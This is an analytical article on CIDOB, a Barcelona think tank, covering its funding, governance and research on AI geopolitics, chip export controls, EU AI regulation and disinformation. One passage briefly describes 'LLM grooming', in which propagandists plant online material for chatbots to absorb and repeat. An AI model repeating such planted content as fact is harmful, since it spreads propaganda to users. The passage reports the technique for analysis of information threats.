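# CIDOB (Barcelona Centre for International Affairs) on the geopolitics of artificial intelligence

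## CIDOB and how it works on AI

CIDOB, the Barcelona Centre for International Affairs, is a think tank on world politics. Its researchers write about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly as a question of power: which states and companies control the technology, how far European law can bind them, what armies and propagandists do with it, and what happens when a city government starts to use it. This field is usually called the geopolitics of AI, the study of how AI changes the distribution of power among states, companies and regions. CIDOB was a general foreign-affairs institute with a modest budget and many other subjects when it began working on AI, and that background explains much of what is distinctive about its work in the field.

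### A private foundation on public money

CIDOB opened in 1973 as a documentation centre and became a private foundation in 1979, according to its profile on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public. Its initials still stand for a Catalan phrase meaning "International Information and Documentation Centre in Barcelona".

CIDOB is legally a private foundation but is counted as part of the public sector in the national accounts. European accounting rules class a body as public when public authorities can determine its programme and its sales cover less than half of its costs. If no single administration holds a majority of the votes on the governing board, accountants assign the body to the one with the largest share. The Catalan government therefore has to include CIDOB in its own figures even though it does not control it, and it published the foundation's budget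 in an annex to the budget law of July 2026 (Generalitat de Catalunya, 2026). The budget totals €2.94 million, including €2.11 million for staff.

| Source of income, 2026 budget | Euros | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catalan government | 850,000 | 29% |
| City councils | 849,000 | 29% |
| Barcelona provincial council | 453,645 | 15% |
| Spanish state | 317,895 | 11% |
| EU funds | 235,551 | 8% |
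| Private companies | 121,543 | 4% |
| Sales and services | 61,665 | 2% |
| Other local bodies | 50,000 | 2% |

Spanish public bodies thus provide about 86% of the money, and their share has grown. CIDOB's *Convenis i subvencions 2024* (2025), a line-by-line list of grants, records €368,600 from the Catalan government in 2024, and the figure had more than doubled two years later. European project money has fallen. CIDOB expected €862,000 from it in its *Pressupost 2021* (2024), the 2024 list adds up to about €599,000, and the 2026 budget has €236,000. The categories may not match exactly between documents, but the drop is too large for that to explain it. Core funding usually leaves researchers freer to choose their subjects than a grant with a fixed work plan, so the shift probably makes it easier to take up a fast-moving topic like AI, though it also ties the institute more closely to governments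 in Spain.

CET Auditores' *Informe de Auditoría de las Cuentas Anuales* (2025) gave CIDOB's 2024 accounts a clean opinion. The firm identified the €1.48 million of operating subsidies as a main audit risk because the sums are large and booking them to the right year takes judgement. For the study of AI, it matters more that no technology company appears in the 2024 list of grants. The private grants on the list came from banks and foundations, including Banco Santander (€13,000) and the foundation of the savings bank "la Caixa" (€40,000).

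Five public bodies fund CIDOB as trustees: the Catalan government, Barcelona's city council, the Spanish foreign ministry, the provincial council and the metropolitan authority. The board also includes individual trustees and meets in full twice a year, according to CIDOB's page on the board. In October 2024, the individual trustees were mostly academics, business people and former officials. Javier Solana, a former EU foreign policy chief, was honorary chairman.

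CIDOB's president is now Josep Borrell, another former holder of that EU post. The board proposed him in December 2024 to succeed the historian Antoni Segura, when Borrell had just finished five years as the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs (The Diplomat in Spain, 2024). CIDOB linked the appointment to "a new stage of growth" made possible by an agreement among its institutional trustees on structural funding. That agreement fits the jump in the Catalan contribution. Pol Morillas is the director. Both men were in post in September 2026, when Europa Press, in *Borrell alerta de la "normalización de la polarización"* (2026), and RTVE, in *Morillas, sobre ONU* (2026), referred to them as president and director.

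CIDOB calls itself independent, and its spread of funders gives the claim some support, since none provides as much as a third of its funding. For its work on AI, the claim is weakest in relation to the city of Barcelona. The city has a seat on CIDOB's board, helps fund its research on cities (€210,013 in 2024, on top of its contribution as a trustee) and is a partner in the observatory through which CIDOB studies AI in city government.

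### AI without a department

CIDOB has no AI programme, and its researchers approach the subject from their existing fields. In its report on 2024, CIDOB set out four thematic lines of research (global geopolitics and security, migration, global cities, and sustainable development) and four regional ones (Europe, the wider Mediterranean, Latin America and the Atlantic, and a joint line for Asia-Pacific and sub-Saharan Africa). None is devoted to AI or to technology in general.

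Carme Colomina, who works on the European Union and on disinformation, approaches AI through its effects on public debate and through EU regulation. Javier Borràs works on China. Marta Galceran-Vercher studies cities and the governance of AI, and Alexandra Vidal works on the Atlas of Urban AI, a public database of city projects. The Atlas belongs to the Global Observatory of Urban Artificial Intelligence (GOUAI), which CIDOB leads with the cities of Barcelona, Amsterdam and London. Colomina edited the research team's December 2025 outlook, and Borràs and Galceran-Vercher contributed to it.

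One advantage of this arrangement is that someone who writes about Chinese AI policy after years of writing about China is less likely to mistake a slogan for a strategy. The disadvantage is that AI competes with CIDOB's other subjects for attention, most clearly with migration. In 2024, four projects on migrants and migration (BRIDGES, DIGNITYFIRM, Whole-COMM and a European website on integration) brought in about €223,000 of the €599,000 that CIDOB booked from European projects. The two projects closest to AI, though neither was specifically about it, brought in about €150,000. They were DigiDem-EU, on technology, democracy and rights in the EU, and DE-CONSPIRATOR, a three-year project on threats to information.

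CIDOB's public programme for 2024 had a similar balance. The five talks in its current affairs series were about Taiwan's election, the war in Ukraine, the war in Gaza, the EU's role in both wars, and climate and gender. The annual security conference was about the EU's new political cycle.

### What each kind of publication can carry

CIDOB's publications express their authors' views, not the institute's position. If Borràs makes an argument about Beijing, for example, a colleague may disagree with it in print. The amount of evidence behind a claim also varies a good deal between publication formats.

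CIDOB's most demanding publication is its journal, *Revista CIDOB d'Afers Internacionals*, which publishes peer-reviewed academic articles. CIDOB reported on its *News* page that the journal had again renewed its quality seal from FECYT, Spain's public foundation for science and technology, in 2024. The *Notes Internacionals* are policy papers that present several pages of sourced argument but do not go through the journal's peer review. *Opinions* are short commentaries on events, best read as informed judgement. *Briefings* often record discussions at a meeting, as the one on the 2024 security conference does. CIDOB also publishes longer reports and monographs.

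The yearbook, by contrast, is a large volume for which CIDOB commissions outside specialists. The 2026 edition (CIDOB, 2025) opens with an essay by Borrell and Morillas and includes pieces by Inu Manak on the world trade system and Mona Ali on the dollar. Its three main parts cover the new economic order, the geopolitics of climate change and the future of war. None is devoted to AI, but AI was prominent enough in the material on war that the newspaper *Ara* put "wars with artificial intelligence" in the summary above its report on the launch, Carey's *The world is heading towards a major clash of models* (2025).

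### The annual outlook

Every December CIDOB publishes a paper on ten issues that it expects to shape the following year, and describes it as a foresight exercise by its team. The paper appears in the *Notes* series but, unusually, is written by a large group. Colomina (2025) coordinated and edited *The World in 2026*, with contributions from 34 named colleagues, including Morillas, Segura and Jordi Bacaria, a former director. The paper does not mark who wrote which passage, so the rule that a publication carries its author's views is less helpful here than elsewhere. Readers can attribute a forecast about AI only to the group, and cannot tell whether a specialist in the subject drafted it.

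The process has changed over time. CIDOB worked with EsadeGeo, a centre at the Esade business school, on *The World in 2022*, edited by Soler i Lecha (2021). The schedule has hardly changed. The team closed that text on 14 December 2021 and the 2026 edition on 15 December 2025, so the 2027 edition is due in mid-December 2026.

In the 2026 edition, the team sorted its ten issues by how various actors would fare: winners, opportunists, the resistant, and those "lost in transition". Two of the ten deal with AI, one as a military matter and the other as a matter of investment. The third issue, among the winners, is "More weapons, troops and military AI", and the fifth is whether the technology bubble will slow down. AI also comes up briefly elsewhere. For example, a passage on peace deals as business mentions KoBold Metals, a company that uses AI to look for minerals and has signed contracts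 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The other eight issues cover subjects such as intervention, youth protest, climate policy and the state of democracy in the United States.

The outlook is meant to cover many topics, and its sourcing is uneven. Its few pages on rearmament cite SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. But for military spending on AI, they cite a projection of more than $30 billion by 2028 from EuroDev, a business-development company, and link to a post on the company's blog. The

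 figure matters here because it later appeared elsewhere.

### Routes to policymakers

In its report on 2024, CIDOB says it tries to influence how public institutions make decisions and to offer them alternative views. Its contacts with officials are easy to document, but showing that they changed a policy would take different evidence, such as an amendment that follows a CIDOB recommendation or an official's account of why a text was worded as it was.

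Commissioned work is the most direct route, because someone inside the institution has asked for it. CIDOB (2024) lists a framework contract to supply the European Parliament with foreign-policy expertise from September 2019 to August 2024. CIDOB budgeted only €13,900 from the contract for 2021 and recorded €1,850 in its list for 2022. Money is a poor measure of such work, though, since Colomina's 2021 study of disinformation for the Parliament reached an audience that most think-tank papers never get.

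EU-funded research projects must address policymakers as well as researchers. In BRIDGES, for example, a three-year project on stories about migration that CIDOB led, the twelve partner organisations produced 32 working papers and three policy briefs that turned the findings into recommendations, and held more than 30 events. CIDOB reports the project's effect as a count of outputs, which is normal for projects of this kind but gives little indication of whether any ministry acted on them.

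CIDOB also brings officials to Barcelona. Since 2001 it has held working breakfasts for a selected audience of up to a hundred people from government, parties, universities, companies and the press. One guest in October 2024 was Stefano Sannino, then the top civil servant in the EU's diplomatic service. José Manuel Albares, Spain's foreign minister, spoke at CIDOB in February of that year and closed the launch of the yearbook by video in October. The Barcelona offices of the European Parliament and the European Commission run a summer course on the EU with CIDOB, and 184 people took part in 2024. European digital policy was the theme of the fifth forum for young leaders that CIDOB organised with Banco Santander. These events let researchers put arguments to people in office, but often the official speaks and the researchers ask questions.

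People also move between CIDOB and public office. Borrell and Solana both came to CIDOB after running EU foreign policy, and they bring contacts that a research institute could not otherwise get. Agustí Fernández de Losada, who contributed to the outlook for 2022, moved the other way. By April 2025 he represented the Catalan ministry for external action on the board of IBEI, a Barcelona institute for international studies, according to IBEI's *Governing bodies* page. The same ministry pays the Catalan government's €850,000 to CIDOB. Having a former contributor in a ministry makes it more likely that someone there will read a CIDOB paper, but inferring more than that would be a stretch, especially about AI.

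The best-documented case of EU officials using CIDOB's work on AI is the Council of the European Union's *Prospects for 2026* (2026). The in-house research team of the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, compiled this overview of other people's forecasts in January 2026 as a companion to its own. The overview draws on 35 outlooks, 17 of them Western, including those from CIDOB, Chatham House, the *Financial Times*, *Nature* and Vox. The team used CIDOB's outlook for predictions on military AI, digital currencies and social pessimism. In the passage on defence technology, every prediction comes from CIDOB except one about cyber conflict, which comes from the consultancy EY.

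This is real access to the right readers, but the overview's method makes it less impressive. The Council's team normally wanted at least two independent sources for a prediction, and it named a source when it was quoting directly or when a statement rested on a single report. CIDOB's name beside the claims on military AI therefore means they had no second source. One of those claims is the $30 billion figure, which CIDOB's outlook took from the blog of a company, EuroDev. The Council document cites CIDOB, not EuroDev, as the source. The Council's team also attached a disclaimer that the contents are not an official position of the Council or the European Council. Council officials evidently read CIDOB's forecasts closely enough to borrow from them, but the overview does not connect the forecasts to any decision by ministers.

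## Competition over AI among states and companies

Most studies of the geopolitics of AI describe a race between the United States and China, with the European Union some way behind. CIDOB researchers accept that this race matters, but their fullest treatment of the subject, *The other geopolitics of AI* (Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher, 2024), focuses on the Global South's part in AI and on the places, people and worries that the usual accounts leave out. The Global South here means countries outside the main centres of economic and political power, wherever they lie on the map. The article appeared in CIDOB's peer-reviewed journal, and the full text exists only in Spanish, as *Las otras geopolíticas de la inteligencia artificial*. The plural "geopolíticas" refers to the several contests that Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher see under way at once.

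### Five things to compete for

Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher start from the standard account, in which states compete for five things. Their summary, adapted from a report by the investment bank Lazard, also lists the main competitors for each.

| Element | Why it matters | Main countries and regions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | More and better data usually make a trained system more effective | China, India, United States |
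| Hardware | Training and running models takes chips and data centres | United States, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Netherlands |
| Models | Building large models takes frontier research and investment | United States, China, France, Germany, United Kingdom |
| Talent | A shortage of experts holds back everything else | United States, China, Europe, India |
| Regulation | Powers can export their rules and values | Europe, United States, China and eight others |

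The dependence of the United States and China on other countries is clearest in hardware. American companies dominate chip design, and China is the main supplier of raw materials such as gallium and germanium, but both countries need factories in South Korea, Japan and above all Taiwan. According to a CIDOB paper, Taiwan produces 68% of the world's chips and 90% of the most advanced ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print these advanced chips.

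Which country leads in AI models depends on the measure. According to the 2024 AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, China held 61.1% of the world's AI patents, compared with 20.9% for the United States and about 2% for European countries. But the United States led in both influential models and very large ones. Patents seem to be the weaker measure, since a company can file many without building a system that anyone uses.

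According to CIDOB, half the professionals in the American technology industry come from abroad, while countries such as Spain, Italy and India keep losing experts. CIDOB also argues that AI talent should include the people who label training data, most of whom are in the Global South. They rarely appear in talent rankings, although no large model would work without them.

### Governments against governments, and against companies

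The three biggest powers also disagree about who should control the technology. Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher describe the American model as capitalist self-regulation, the Chinese one as techno-authoritarianism and the European one as comprehensive regulation that protects rights. They acknowledge that these labels are broad.

To explain how the models collide, CIDOB's analysis draws on Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules that the rest of the world follows. Bradford calls the three powers "digital empires" because they spread their influence by exporting technology, companies and rules, with little need to control territory. The powers fight "horizontal" battles with each other, for example over the norms that should govern the digital economy, and "vertical" battles with the large technology companies. These battles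 affect each other because a government that wants to restrain a company at home may also need it to extend the government's influence abroad.

The article adds more on the vertical battles, since most research covers only the horizontal ones. Vertical battles also occur in China, where Alibaba and Tencent dominate payments and online commerce and invest in Beijing's digital projects overseas, but their power has become a political problem for the government. The article's clearest Western example is the role of technology companies in the war in Ukraine. Colomina developed the theme in an October 2025 lecture, published as Colomina Saló (2026) in *Geopolítica de la complexitat*. She described large technology corporations as the drivers of an industrial revolution that is shaping world affairs.

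The article compares the combined market value of Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft with the GDP of rich countries. This common measure of corporate power is misleading because market value is what investors will pay today for all of a company's future profits, whereas GDP is one year's output. The companies' control of cloud services, app stores and models is better evidence of what they can make a government do.

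Distrust among governments has increased demand for digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or bloc to control its own data, hardware, software and digital rules. Few countries can achieve this across the whole supply chain, which makes the middle powers worth studying.

### Middle powers and the Emirates

Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher borrow the idea of "geopolitical swing states" from Jared Cohen of the bank Goldman Sachs. Cohen identifies these states by their economic or regulatory weight, a distinctive base of talent and technology, companies that control a critical point in the supply chain, and a national AI strategy with the money and will to carry it out. Examples include India, Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

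The UAE gets the most attention. The country of ten million people created the world's first ministry for AI in 2017 and later opened an AI university. It also developed the Arabic language models Falcon and Jais and released them as open models, which others can download, run and adapt. This gives an alternative to developing countries that cannot afford to build their own systems and fear relying on a great power. CIDOB's work presents the UAE as both an ally and a competitor of Washington and Beijing.

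Later events suggest that the room for manoeuvre is narrower than that. In CIDOB's outlook for 2026, Colomina and the research team report that the UAE signed a deal with OpenAI in May 2025 to build one of the world's largest AI campuses. That November, Microsoft obtained American licences to export advanced Nvidia chips there. A state whose data centres need licences from Washington can bargain, mainly with money and energy, but Washington can still cut off its supply of chips. The UAE looks more like one of the "clients" that get access to the American technology system through transactions than one of the "allies" that help to build it, a distinction drawn in *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, another Spanish think tank.

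### Four neglected concerns

The last part of the article is about what international rules on AI tend to miss. Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher take four concerns from the researcher Marie-Therese Png:

- **Sovereignty and monopoly.** A few companies and regulators control the infrastructure and the rules, and local products come to depend on Western software.
- **Extraction.** Companies take data, cheap labour and minerals from poorer countries. Chile bears the environmental costs of lithium mining, for example, while the profitable refining of minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda and Brazil usually happens elsewhere.
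- **Beta testing.** Companies try out unfinished systems where legal protection is weak. The authors cite Cambridge Analytica, which used election-prediction tools in Kenya and Nigeria before it used them in the United States and Britain. Imported systems may also fail because their training data represent local people badly or not at all.
- **Data labour.** Workers label images and text or moderate content for low pay, often without a contract. They include residents of poor districts in Nairobi and Kolkata and refugees in Kenya and Lebanon.

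The CIDOB paper follows Png in arguing that countries of the Global South should share in governing AI, rather than only comment on rules that others have drafted.

The article is a literature review without new data, so each claim is only as strong as the study it cites. Its examples of data labour are concrete and come from several places. The argument about sovereignty and monopoly is the least developed of the four, although it matters most to governments.

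China poses a deeper difficulty for the article, which concedes that the country's lead in AI makes the division between North and South more problematic than ever. Its discussion of minerals includes China among the countries that profit from refining. The article also concedes that the four concerns exist in rich countries, and one of its examples of data labour comes from Finnish prisons. The countries with the most leverage over the supply chain, such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, are not on the margins of the world economy. The article makes a convincing case that AI involves more than three great powers and that poorer countries bear burdens the usual analysis leaves out, but it gives much less reason to think that those countries can change the terms on which they take part.

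### Can chip controls contain China?

*DeepSeek, IA y chips* (Borràs, 2025), by CIDOB's China researcher Javier Borràs, examines the American attempt to slow Chinese AI by restricting exports of advanced chips. The controls were based on the idea that AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power, so a country without data centres full of advanced chips should be unable to train leading models.

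Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to the best American ones, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value. According to Borràs, DeepSeek had used about 2,000 Nvidia chips where large technology companies typically used around 16,000, and had spent a tenth of what Meta spent on computing power. He concluded that this undermined the theory behind the controls. Chinese companies also got around the controls by buying chips on the black market and renting computing power in South-East Asia. He warned that in the longer run the controls gave China a reason to build a technology system that Washington could no longer influence, and cost Nvidia revenue that it could have spent on research.

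Borràs reports that DeepSeek's own chief executive called the lack of advanced chips the company's biggest challenge. This is the best evidence that chips still matter, which Borràs does not deny. Companies with eight times as many chips can also adopt DeepSeek's efficient methods, and may then pull further ahead. Counting only the chips used in one training run leaves out those used in earlier experiments. Companies also need chips to serve users after training, so a shortage can hold back adoption even when a model is good. Smuggling may be a reason to enforce the export controls better.

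In late 2026, the best Chinese open models trail the strongest American ones by some months. The controls have therefore not kept China away from the frontier, though they may have helped to keep it from taking the lead. Efficiency is one possible reason the gap is small. Another is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Washington and Beijing are in dispute over its use. The more China's progress depends on distillation, the less evidence it provides about whether China could lead without American models to learn from.

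Borràs expected the Trump administration to intensify the arms-race mentality, but its policy on chips was more mixed. Colomina and colleagues note that in December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell AI chips to China with a 25% tariff. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, the United States aims to keep a "moving gap" of 18 months over China by guarding the newest generation of chips, selling older ones, and using the income to fund the next design. This policy addresses Borràs's objection about Nvidia's lost revenue while still seeking to maintain a lead.

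### Open models and diffusion

Nine months later, in *Open models and practical diffusion*, Borràs (2025) questioned whether such a lead matters as much as Washington thinks. The leading American laboratories are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that reasons better than humans across a broad range of tasks, and successive US governments have made reaching it before China a national goal. Borràs argues that China is pursuing a different goal.

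He draws his history from Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of technology and great-power competition. Ding studied general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, which are useful across a whole economy. The country that gained the most power from each technology was the one that spread it most widely through its economy, not necessarily the one that invented it. The gains usually took ten or twenty years to appear.

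Borràs argues that Chinese policy follows this logic. The government's "AI+" plan promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, public administration and other sectors, and Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to focus on applications. Open models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen help because they are free and flexible, and Qwen comes in sizes that fit anything from a small drone to industrial machinery. Start-ups in the United States and Japan also use these models. If enough of the world builds on Chinese models, Beijing could gain influence over technical standards and the values built into them. Borràs quotes the Chinese academic Di Dongsheng, who compares the plan to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside, with the Global South as the countryside.

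The argument combines two claims that need separate evidence. Ding's history is about diffusion within a country. If a Japanese company becomes more productive with Qwen, the growth happens in Japan. China's benefit would have to come from influence over standards, and the history of steam and electricity provides little evidence about that. A free model that anyone can modify may give its maker less control than a paid service would. Borràs admits that indebted local governments and a weak private investment sector hold back diffusion even within China.

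Supporters of the American approach can also reply that AI may break the historical pattern because, unlike a steam engine, it may be able to help design its successor. If advanced models can do a large share of that research, a lead of a few months could grow before rivals have had ten years to spread the older technology. Borràs does not really address this possibility, which is the main reason to doubt that Ding's timetable will hold. A country may well need both to develop leading models and to spread their use, since it would gain little from spreading a model that is no longer competitive.

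In October 2026, an analysis listed on the *Artificial intelligence* page of Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, described Beijing as planning to export AI rules and models before its chips, much as Borràs had argued. A day earlier, Bruegel had covered a development that complicates the rest of his reading, a Chinese move to constrain foreign use of its models, and concluded that Europe may need to do more to develop its own. Nobody can recall models that users have already downloaded, but countries that plan to build on the next Chinese release now have a reason to ask whether it will be open to them.

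### Europe's rules under pressure

CIDOB's work on Europe's place in this contest is mostly about rules. In its title, *Europa, la tercera vía de la transformación tecnológica* (Colomina, 2021) presents Europe as a "third way" in technology. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses, Colomina wrote in *Una IA ética* (2023) that the Union was once again staking everything on its credibility as a regulator. She welcomed the law as a first but also reported critics' view that it was too narrow because it covers risky uses but not harms inherent in the technology. She also pointed out that European governments regulate automated decision-making while increasingly relying on it themselves.

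The EU's strategy relies on its credibility as a regulator, so it is vulnerable if the EU hesitates. In CIDOB's December 2025 outlook, Colomina and colleagues argued that concerted pressure from large technology platforms and the Trump administration had put "a dent in the EU's regulatory framework". Their main example was the digital omnibus, a package the European Commission had proposed in November to simplify EU digital law. It would delay the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to late 2027.

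The Commission itself cited competitiveness, and there is independent support for that explanation. The Spanish research foundation Funcas, in *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), says policymakers probably feared that strict early rules, on top of dependence on American infrastructure, would put European companies at a further disadvantage. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy had also made competitiveness a priority before Trump returned to office. FEPS, a progressive European foundation, comes closer to CIDOB's view in *EU digital policy in 2025* (2026) and warns that simplification could turn into deregulation.

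The two explanations overlap, because dependence on American technology makes Europe easier to pressure and its companies anxious. The outlook shows that the pressure existed and that the Commission proposed a delay, but it doesn't show that the pressure caused the proposal, which would take evidence from inside the negotiations.

Pressure seems to explain only part of the final law. The Commission had proposed tying the delay to readiness for the new rules, but legislators set fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, and those embedded in products from 2 August 2028, as Leaseurope (2026) reported. The outlook was therefore right about the delay, but legislators also made changes that are hard to explain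 as concessions to technology companies. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they banned AI practices that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material, and they gave the EU's AI Office new powers to investigate and enforce.

The delay may not help European business. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, written before the final vote, criticised the Commission for proposing the changes without a full impact assessment and warned that looser rules could entrench foreign technology companies. By contrast, Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone the burdens without removing them. Funcas adds that a Union that announces ambitious rules and then postpones them may lose some of its power to set standards elsewhere, a prospect that would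 worry Colomina.

CIDOB's team was less successful with a related forecast, that the EU would probably put less emphasis on economic security in 2026 because reducing its reliance on the United States would hurt growth. In June the Commission instead presented a Tech Sovereignty Package. *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026) describes two proposed laws, one on cloud computing and AI and the other on chips, plus strategies for open-source software and for digital technology in the energy sector. Europe imports more than 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, so the proposals start from a weak position. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, questions whether the Commission can maintain its resolve.

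Analysts also disagree about what Europe should aim for. Bruegel's *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) argues that Europe has more to gain from sound regulation and from adopting the best AI available anywhere than from developing its own. This is close to Borràs's case for diffusion, but it leaves open what happens when a foreign supplier or government withdraws access, a problem that worries advocates of digital sovereignty.

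### The forecast of a technology slowdown

Access to AI also depends on investors continuing to fund it. Under the heading "Tech bubble slowdown?", Colomina and the team asked whether AI could earn enough to justify the money going into it. Seven American technology companies made up a third of the S&P 500 share index. According to the team, the United States would have come close to a recession in 2025 without investment in AI and data centres, so a slowdown there would hurt growth worldwide.

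They were most worried about circular investment. Nvidia agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI signed a $300 billion deal for cloud services with Oracle, and Oracle spends tens of billions on Nvidia's chips. If one company in the circle cannot pay, the next loses revenue it was counting on. Circular deals are a real danger, but they do not on their own prove that there is a bubble. That depends on whether customers outside the circle will pay enough for AI to cover its cost, and the outlook has no figures on this. The claim about recession probably also overstates how much the American economy depends on AI spending, because much of that spending goes on imported hardware, which does not add to American GDP.

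The slowdown had not come by early December 2026, when demand from AI data centres was still strong enough to make memory chips scarce. The forecast cannot fairly be called wrong, because the team put it as a question and gave no probability. They also did not say what level of investment or share prices would count as a slowdown, so it would be equally hard to credit them if one came in 2027.

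## AI in disinformation and war

Many of the companies competing in AI also run the platforms where people follow politics, and a growing number of them sell to armies. Colomina wrote about disinformation on those platforms well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. CIDOB's work on military AI is more recent, and outside specialists wrote most of the detailed parts.

### The loss of the gatekeepers

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. When people share it because they believe it, it is called misinformation. In April 2020, Colomina and the philosopher Daniel Innerarity edited an issue of CIDOB's journal on disinformation and "the crisis of the intermediaries", meaning the newspapers and broadcasters that used to decide which claims reached a large public. In *Introducción* (2020), they argued that once anyone could publish, public debate split into groups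 with their own supposed truths, and new intermediaries such as influencers and fact-checkers appeared. They worried that citizens need some information in common before they can argue about policy, though they did not think democracy exists to find the truth.

In *Desorden informativo en la UE*, Colomina Saló and Pérez-Soler (2022) explained why social media platforms make poor gatekeepers. Platforms sell their users' attention to advertisers, so their algorithms favour posts that provoke a reaction, as false stories often do. A study cited in the paper found that false stories were up to 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones.

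### How a campaign works

In a short piece on cognitive warfare for CIDOB's 2026 yearbook, Colomina describes how propagandists exploit this system. Cognitive warfare is the attempt to gain an advantage in conflict by shaping what people perceive and believe. A campaign usually starts from an existing social division. The organisers make content to aggravate it, then spread the content through automated fake accounts and paid freelancers. They also fake its popularity by trading likes or using malicious browser extensions that act without the user's permission. Anyone can buy these services on a black market.

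Fake popularity matters because it distorts recommendation algorithms and misleads people. An algorithm counts a burst of likes as a sign of interest and shows the post to more real users, who may take the same number as a sign that others agree. Some of them share the post, while others keep quiet, especially if the campaign includes harassment.

In *Opinión pública masiva*, an article in CIDOB's journal, Saura García and Calvo (2024) argue that machine-made content can now make a view appear to have majority support. They call the result "synthetic public opinion". They draw on Alexis de Tocqueville and John Stuart Mill, who feared that people stop voicing their views when the majority seems to be against them. The article makes a philosophical case for expecting this effect but does not measure it.

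AI changes some of these steps more than others, most clearly the making of content. Colomina gives the example of the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in 2025, when AI-generated video flooded social networks alongside older tricks such as recycled footage and clips from video games. Software that detects the emotional tone of posts can also help organisers choose an audience. Organisers could already produce fake likes without advanced AI.

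In a newer technique that researchers call "LLM grooming", propagandists plant material online for chatbots to absorb and repeat. Colomina says this happened during the Los Angeles protests of summer 2025. She acknowledges that chatbots also make things up, so a wrong answer alone does not show that anyone planted it.

Her statistics are weaker than her description. She writes that since November 2022 phishing attacks have increased more than fortyfold and deepfakes more than twentyfold, but gives no source for either number. Phishing is mainly used to steal passwords and money, so its growth is poor evidence about propaganda. The International Panel on the Information Environment studied the use of generative AI in the 2024 elections worldwide and found that 90% of cases involved creating content. Only 4% involved targeting messages at narrow groups of voters, although such targeting is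 hard to detect.

### Exposure, belief and votes

Colomina expects computing power, rather than people, to create the disinformation of the future. Evidence from 2024 points to a larger role for people. A content analysis published in 2026 covers 662 items that fact-checkers judged false during the 2024 campaigns for the US presidency and the European Parliament. The American items came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the European ones from a database with contributions from 52 organisations in 20 member states. The coders agreed closely, scoring 0.91 where 1 is perfect agreement.

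| Share of false items | US election | European election |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread by anonymous users | 39% | 38% |
| Spread by influencers | 16% | 7% |
| Spread by candidates | 16% | 3% |
| With an identifiable source | 91% | 81% |
| With emotional content | 81% | 41% |
| Circulating after election day | 18% | 20% |

The "anonymous users" are ordinary people's profiles, not bots. The results therefore fit much better with another of Colomina's claims, that disinformation campaigns depend more on domestic than on foreign resources. But fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are already prominent, and a network of bots that only inflates likes would hardly appear in their files.

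The study measured what circulated, but not how many people saw each item, believed it or changed their vote because of it. For example, 25.6% of the items cast doubt on the integrity of the elections. This shows what the people spreading them wanted to attack, but not whether voters lost any trust.

Colomina (2024) offers little evidence that disinformation affects votes. Her chapter *Elections under suspicion*, written before that year's European elections, cites research showing that polarisation between parties can mobilise voters through their emotions. She then reasons "by the same logic" that disinformation can mobilise supporters and demobilise opponents. This hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it would require following the same people before and after they saw false content, or comparing them with similar people who did not see it.

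Citing a policy guide from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Colomina also notes that television and trusted members of a community strongly influence what people believe. If so, a false post may have little effect on its own but much more when a politician or local broadcaster repeats it.

Disinformation can do harm even if it changes no votes. European Parliament elections consist of 27 national elections, and a study that Colomina cites warned that a successful attack in one country could cast doubt on the whole process. In autumn 2023, alleged AI-generated recordings designed to create such distrust had already disrupted the campaigns in Slovakia and Poland.

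### Regulation and free expression

The EU first treated disinformation as a Russian problem. In 2015 it created a unit in its diplomatic service to identify false stories from Russian media and platforms. It turned to technology companies after the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first election victory. Facebook, Google and Twitter signed a voluntary code of practice in 2018, and the code stayed voluntary when the Commission updated it in 2022.

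The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted that year, is binding. It requires platforms to disclose more about how their recommendation systems work and who pays for the ads they show, and the Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Since July 2025, the code has also been a benchmark for whether the large platforms that signed it comply with the DSA.

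The main objection to all this is that much disinformation is legal. When a government urges a company to remove legal but "harmful" posts, it restricts speech in a way it might struggle to justify in court, and it leaves the decision to a private firm. Colomina Saló and Pérez-Soler report that critics call this the "privatisation of censorship", and they take the point seriously themselves. They recall that Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021 without a court ruling, and that the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, warned at the time about the platforms' power.

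Their answer starts from human rights. Platforms should account for what they promote and remove, and courts should decide what is illegal. Regulators can also act against fake accounts and hidden sponsors without ruling on whether a post is true. Colomina had also written about rights earlier. In 2020, she and Innerarity wrote that people need protection from the instruments they use against lies, and her 2021 study for the European Parliament was about disinformation, democracy and human rights.

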